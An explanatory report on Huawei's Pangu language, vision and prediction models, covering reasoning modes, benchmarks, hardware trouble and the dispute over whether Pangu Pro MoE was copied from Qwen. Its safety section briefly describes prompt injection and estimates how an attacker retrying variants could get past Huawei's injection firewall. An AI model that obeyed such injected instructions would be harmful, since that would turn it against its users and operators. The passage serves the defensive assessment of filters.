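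Choosing fast mode for a question that needs slow mode can greatly reduce accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.9 per cent on AIME 2024 in slow mode and 35.8 per cent in fast mode. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 79.0 in slow mode and 67.2 in fast mode. The team developed the automatic choice between modes mainly on mathematics. It is hard to predict from the maths results how the model would classify, for example, a health insurance question that needs no calculation but depends on an obscure exception.

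Huawei Cloud said that switching between fast answers and slow reasoning made the model eight times as efficient overall, but didn't say what it compared the model with or what mix of questions it used. If the comparison was with a model that always reasons slowly and uses similar computation per question, at least seven out of eight questions would have to take the fast route, even if fast answers used no computation. A public hotline might get that many easy questions, but an engineering office probably wouldn't. The version of the 718-billion-parameter model that Huawei published in October 2025 reasons slowly by default. According to the installation guide, users can get a fast answer by adding a short tag to a question.

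### DeepDiver and web research

DeepDiver answers questions that need several searches. It first reasons about what information it has and what is missing, then either writes a search query or gives a final answer. If it searches, it adds the retrieved pages to its notes and repeats the process.

Researchers at Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI laboratory, built the system by training a 7-billion-parameter model. *Pangu DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of about 24,000 training questions built from Wikipedia and the open web. One question is about the price of a night ticket to a Halloween event in Shenzhen for an adult who is 125 centimetres tall. Others are riddles that describe something without naming it.

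The model first imitated about 5,500 example answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It then practised on 5,000 questions with a live search engine, making several attempts at each. Training made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average for the same question. If every attempt without a search failed and at least one with a search succeeded, the successful attempts that used a search received a bonus. This taught the model to search when it needed to, without rewarding it for searching every time. Another language model marked the answers, leniently at first and more strictly later.

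Shi and colleagues found that the small model performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 on questions that required the web. Their own test had only 275 questions, all with short answers that a marker could check. Huawei Cloud advertised the more ambitious tasks of writing research reports of over 10,000 words and answering questions of more than ten steps within five minutes, but it gave no error rate for either. A long report has far more room for mistakes than a short answer, and its reader may check only a few of the claims.

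### Vision and prediction

The vision model in Pangu 5.5 has 30 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest one in Huawei's earlier white paper, and it also uses a mixture of experts. It accepts photographs, infrared images, radar data, light spectra and point clouds from laser scanners. Huawei Cloud's announcement doesn't give the number of experts or active parameters, so it is unclear how much computation each image requires.

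Huawei also built a generator that makes artificial images of rare faults. The vision model trains on these alongside real images, which could help with the shortage of accident footage from mines. But the vision model could learn the quirks of the generated images instead of the faults. Only a test on real faults that neither model has seen would show whether it does, and the announcement doesn't include one.

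The prediction model changed more fundamentally. Pangu 3.0 chose from about 2,000 small models and merged their results, whereas 5.5 uses a single pretrained model that Huawei calls a "triplet transformer". A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and it learns how each item in a sequence relates to the others. The prediction model converts three types of factory data (tables of process settings, machine readings over time, and inspection images) into the same kind of numerical code, then processes them together to predict a quantity such as the strength of cement.

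In a kiln, for example, the network could relate a change in the raw materials to a temperature rise an hour later and to the appearance of the finished clinker. Separate models for each type of data might miss these connections. Huawei Cloud doesn't define the "triplet", which may mean the three types of data. It says the design greatly improves accuracy, but it published no comparison with the older collection of models.

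### Test scores and their date

In May 2025, the Pangu Team compared Pangu Ultra MoE with the original DeepSeek-R1, then four months old.

| Test | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.3 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 83.5 | 84.0 |
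| MedQA (medicine) | 87.1 | 85.8 |

The two models performed roughly equally. AIME has 30 questions a year, so the 1.5-point gap on AIME 2024 is less than half a question. By the time Pangu 5.5 went on sale in June, DeepSeek had released an improved R1 that scored 87.5 on AIME 2025. Developing Telecoms reported that Zhang Ping'an still placed Pangu in the top rank with models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. He had a stronger point about hardware, since the other leading models had trained on American chips and Huawei had come close to them without using any.

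Huawei soon beat this result with a model about a tenth of the size. The model card for *openPangu-R-72B-2512* lists scores of 81.3 on AIME 2025 and 83.2 on GPQA Diamond. By December 2026, tests like these no longer distinguish the leading models. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

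### Running models outside Huawei

Huawei Cloud said in June 2025 that CloudMatrix 384, a system that connects 384 Ascend chips with fast links, produces 2,300 tokens a second per chip when running models, nearly four times what the chips produce without those links. That September, it said the system's performance per chip was three to four times that of the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export rules. The H20 was a relevant rival in China, but it performed well below Nvidia's best chips.

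An outside user had a harder time. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of a DeepSeek model on 16 Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of the software that connects the chips to vLLM, a popular program for running language models. One fault silently corrupted the output. Two features meant to increase speed didn't work with the version that handled images, so Yu had to leave them off. The chips sometimes crashed under sustained load, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

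Speed peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. Both versions eventually worked correctly, and Yu considers the hardware capable.

These results don't refute Huawei's figures, because Yu used one machine rather than a CloudMatrix, ran no Pangu model, and calls the speed measurements coarse. Later software may also have fixed some of the faults. But Huawei's engineers designed Pangu and its software around the chips, and a customer running another model doesn't have that advantage. Some of Pangu's speed also depends on delicate features such as speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Pangu Pro MoE produces 1,148 tokens a second per card without it and 1,528 with it, but Yu found that the safest setup for the DeepSeek model left it off. A customer who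 uses Pangu over the internet can leave such problems to Huawei, but a bank that runs models on its own premises needs people who can deal with them.

### Safety tests and filters

Huawei has disclosed little about safety. The published results for Pangu Ultra MoE, Pangu Embedded and openPangu-R-72B-2512 include no test of whether the models refuse dangerous requests. The description of Pangu Pro MoE's reinforcement learning lists rewards for correct answers, human preferences, proper format and avoiding repetition, but none specifically for safety.

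Pangu Ultra MoE correctly answered 70.3 per cent of the short factual questions in a Chinese test, compared with 63.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. On a test of whether summaries stay faithful to their source, openPangu-R-72B-2512 scored 96.5 per cent in fast mode and 97.1 per cent in slow mode, according to its model card. A model can do well on this test and still invent facts when it has no document to work from. The card also states that the model's accuracy and safety are not guaranteed. Huawei trained the 7-billion-parameter model in Pangu 5.5 to recognise the limits of its knowledge and added a check on its reasoning, but Developing Telecoms gives no figures for the effect.

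Huawei Cloud sells content filtering as a separate layer, the Model Application Firewall. It compares requests with millions of rules and screens for prohibited content and prompt injections, which are instructions designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. Huawei Cloud says the firewall detects over 95 per cent of injections. At exactly 95 per cent, an attacker who tried 14 unrelated versions would have about an even chance of getting at least one through. The company doesn't say how many harmless requests the firewall blocks, which would matter to a hotline whose callers describe crimes, drugs or illness in their own words.

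## How Huawei's research labs and cloud business shared the work

Huawei Cloud sells the firewall, but most of the language models behind it come from Noah's Ark Lab. The lab is part of 2012 Labs, Huawei's central research organisation, and works on language, computer vision and recommendation systems, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*. For language models, it is roughly true that the lab trains a general model and Huawei Cloud then adapts it to an industry, packages it and finds the customers. This usual account is wrong for the weather model, and it leaves out several other groups that did part of the work.

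### Who built which models

Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, supported the first Pangu language model. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges both, along with Noah's Ark Lab and Huawei's Central Software Institute, but not Huawei Cloud, which presented Pangu to the public the month the paper came out. The team trained the largest version, which had 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 Ascend chips, and was still looking for a way to give companies access. The paper also lists poetry among the model's strengths, whereas Huawei Cloud promoted Pangu two years later as a model that doesn't write poems.

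Huawei developed the next big language model in-house. *PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 authors, with 14 from Noah's Ark Lab, three from the company's Distributed and Parallel Software Lab, and none from Huawei Cloud. They trained a model with 1.085 trillion parameters on only 512 Ascend chips in about 100 days.

The researchers had industrial customers in mind. PanGu-Σ sorts text by domain, such as finance, law or Python code, and each domain has its own group of experts. Within each group, a fixed random table assigns each token to an expert. Because no other domain uses those experts, engineers can extract one group, along with the layers that all domains share, and install them as a smaller model for a single industry. Ren and colleagues expected such a model to have tens of billions of parameters, which a customer could realistically run.

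The division of work in 2025 is harder to determine because the researchers signed *Pangu Pro MoE* only as "Pangu Team, Huawei". The core contributors included Wang Yunhe, who had become head of Noah's Ark Lab that March. The lab also responded when outsiders questioned the model's origin, so it evidently had a leading role. The team put a lot of text from industrial domains into the first and longest phase of pretraining, which covered 9.6 trillion tokens. Under the three-layer scheme of Pangu 3.0, that material would have belonged to the industry models.

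Huawei Cloud did its own research on weather. Bi, Xie and colleagues listed Huawei Cloud as their employer in the *Nature* paper on Pangu-Weather. Their senior author, Tian Qi, had been chief scientist for computer vision at Noah's Ark Lab, and his group at Huawei Cloud also worked on Pangu's vision model. Companies outside Huawei also helped build the industry models. In mining, Shandong Energy trained models at its own centre, and Yunding designed the applications.

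### The 0.927 correlation

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis of the model on GitHub. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, argued that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B.

The accusers suspected that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, which means copying an ordinary model's parameters into a mixture of experts and continuing training from there. Upcycling is a normal technique that Huawei had used openly to build PanGu-Σ from PanGu-α, and Qwen's licence allows reuse with credit. The accusation was damaging because Huawei had claimed to have trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch.

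The evidence came from the attention step, which uses four grids of parameters in every layer, called the Q, K, V and O matrices. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each matrix, which measures how widely its numbers spread around their average. Both models have 48 layers, so each model had 48 values for each type of matrix. The group rescaled each series to remove differences in overall size, then calculated the correlation between the two models. A correlation of 1 means the values rise and fall in perfect proportion from layer to layer, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

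Suppose the spread of the Q matrix in three successive layers is 0.020, 0.030 and 0.025 in one model, and 0.040, 0.060 and 0.050 in another. The correlation is exactly 1, though every value in the second model is twice as large. The models' individual parameters could also be completely different, because the method compares only their spread.

Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models the group compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also checked a documented case of upcycling, in which Alibaba had turned a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts, and found that the pattern survived the conversion. The feed-forward networks, which are the experts in a mixture of experts, also looked similar in Pangu and Qwen.

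Pangu divides text into tokens differently from Qwen, which counted against the accusation. Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had given random starting values to the tokens that didn't match, but they had no direct evidence.

### How unrelated models can score highly

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) applied the same kind of fingerprint to a larger set of models with known histories. It didn't test Pangu, but its results make 0.927 look less unusual.

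| Pair of models | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B | unrelated | 0.482 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B | unrelated | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | unrelated | 0.952 |
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | unrelated | 0.956 |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | same series, different sizes | 0.984 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and its Instruct version | one derived from the other | 1.000 |

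Five of the 27 unrelated pairs scored above 0.927. Every model derived from its partner scored at least 0.997, so by these figures Pangu would fall among the models that don't share a base. But the derived models had received fairly light additional training, whereas Huawei reported training Pangu Pro MoE on 13 trillion tokens, which could have made a copied model less similar to its source. Chen and colleagues also found generally higher scores than HonestAGI did, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

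Similar design could be an innocent cause of the resemblance between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B. The two models have the same number of layers, width (5,120) and arrangement of attention heads, the parallel units that carry out the attention step. These matching dimensions would make copying easy, but they aren't distinctive. The 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α already had a width of 5,120 and 40 heads in 2021, before Qwen existed. Huawei's team says it chose Pangu Pro MoE's design by simulating how fast different shapes would run on Ascend chips.

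Similar training data may also contribute. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) trained four small models using two datasets and two sets of random starting values. Models with different starting values showed no significant match in their parameters, even when trained on the same data. However, their attention matrices developed some similar patterns, and HonestAGI's method relies mainly on these matrices.

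According to Zhang and Goldstein, the method correctly classified 99.6 per cent of cases on a benchmark of models with known origins. A score near 1 is therefore strong evidence of a shared origin. A score of 0.927 after a very long training run is suspicious enough to investigate, but too ambiguous to prove wrongdoing.

Zhang and Goldstein's own test compares the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside two models. A given position in the list normally keeps its role when one model descends from another, but not when the models were trained independently. The test lines up the lists for tokens that both models share and calculates the odds of such a match occurring by chance. It can work even after a change of tokenizer. When the researchers deleted a small Qwen model's token lists and retrained it with a different tokenizer, the test matched all 896 positions to the original after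 about 5 billion tokens of training. They classed Pangu Pro MoE as a model "of unclear origin" and put its result in a chart without discussing it.

Huawei had the means to train the model from scratch. It reported using about 4,000 chips, and at the efficiency it achieved with its 718-billion-parameter model, training on 13 trillion tokens would take a little over two months. Starting from Qwen's parameters wouldn't have shortened that run, but it could have given the model a better start, or saved time if Huawei had trained on far fewer tokens than it said.

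### The denial and the anonymous account

Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had developed Pangu Pro MoE itself and trained it from scratch on Ascend chips, rather than continuing the training of another company's model, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Zhang (2025) reported in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* that the lab acknowledged basing some of its code for basic components on other open-source models, but said it had followed their licences and kept the copyright notices in the files.

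A copyright notice from Alibaba in Huawei's code would not show that Huawei had copied Qwen's parameters. Many developers share the code that implements attention, whereas the parameters hold what a model has learned and account for nearly all the cost of making it. The lab offered no evidence about the parameters beyond its own word. Training logs and copies of the model saved early in training would have been much more convincing, because a model trained from scratch begins with random parameters. HonestAGI's analysis had meanwhile disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived.

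On 6 July, someone claiming to work on Pangu posted a long text known as *The True Story of Pangu* on GitHub. The author alleged that Huawei had trained on top of other companies' models to keep up with rivals such as DeepSeek. The text described competing teams inside Noah's Ark Lab, some of which supposedly took shortcuts while others slowly trained models from scratch. The author also complained about demands from the cloud and phone businesses. According to Inside Telecom, Huawei declined to comment, and the author didn't answer questions from the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns.

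Nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote the text, so it doesn't establish where the parameters came from. Its account of competing demands is easier to believe, because Pangu 5.0 ranged from a model small enough to run on a phone to one with about a trillion parameters, and a single research lab had to support both.

### Richard Yu takes over

Huawei Cloud merged departments in August 2025 and concentrated on computing, storage, AI platforms, databases and security, according to Chinese press reports at the time. Shortly before October, Richard Yu (Yu Chengdong), who had become known for running Huawei's phone business, took charge of Pangu. Wang Yunhe left in March 2026, a year after he became director of Noah's Ark Lab. That was eight months after the dispute over Qwen, so the timing alone is weak evidence of why he left.

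In June 2026, Richard Yu admitted that Pangu had not been done well. The remark was unusually blunt for a Huawei executive discussing one of the company's main AI products, but it also suited him, since most of the work he was criticising predated his takeover. His background in phones gave him a reason to want a different kind of model, because a phone assistant has to handle whatever its owner asks, while a coal mine can use a model that only measures drill holes.

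openPangu 2.0, which Huawei announced that month, reflected the new priorities. The larger version, Pro, has 505 billion parameters and uses 18 billion for each token, less than half as many as the 718-billion-parameter model used. The smaller version, Flash, has 92 billion parameters and uses 6 billion for each token. At two bytes per parameter, Flash takes up 184 gigabytes, so a customer could run it on four chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, while Pro would almost fill 16 such chips.

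Developers can use the published weights to run or fine-tune either model. The training code, which followed in September, lets other teams study how Huawei trains on Ascend and adapt the method for their own models, which could help Huawei sell chips. These teams can't reproduce Pangu exactly without Huawei's data. The code is also for a 2026 model, so it can't prove how Huawei made Pangu Pro MoE a year earlier.

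Huawei's licence for its open-weight 2025 openPangu models allows commercial use but requires the credit "Powered by openPangu" and forbids use in the European Union. Anyone who wants to build a product on 2.0 should check the licence in that download first. Releasing the weights was still a big change from 2023, when Pangu 3.0 was available only to companies and research institutes. An individual developer with enough hardware could now try a Pangu model without talking to Huawei's sales staff.

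### The withdrawal of November 2026

Huawei Cloud hosted the two openPangu 2.0 models only briefly. It stopped selling them on 6 November, five days after announcing their withdrawal, and gave existing customers until the end of the month to move. Connecting to another model is quick, but a company that had tuned its prompts to openPangu would also have to test whether the replacement answered as well.

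Reports that Huawei had given up selling Pangu were mistaken but understandable, because it was sending Pangu users to competitors such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM. Huawei Cloud replied that it would put an updated open-source version online in the middle of the month, and it released openPangu-2.1-Pro as promised. For the nine days before 15 November, though, new customers could buy neither the old models nor the new one. Huawei's cloud business probably did not depend on Pangu, since otherwise the company would have launched the successor before it stopped selling the old models.

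Unlike the lab, Huawei Cloud doesn't depend on people choosing Pangu. It charges customers to run many companies' models, so it can also earn money from DeepSeek users. It mainly needs customers to stay on its platform.

The notice covered only the two openPangu 2.0 models, not the industry models of the 5.x series. Huawei Cloud's product page still offers Pangu for government offices, banks, factories and weather forecasting, but it doesn't show how many customers still buy it. A railway depot or mine that runs Pangu on its own servers did not need to change anything in November.
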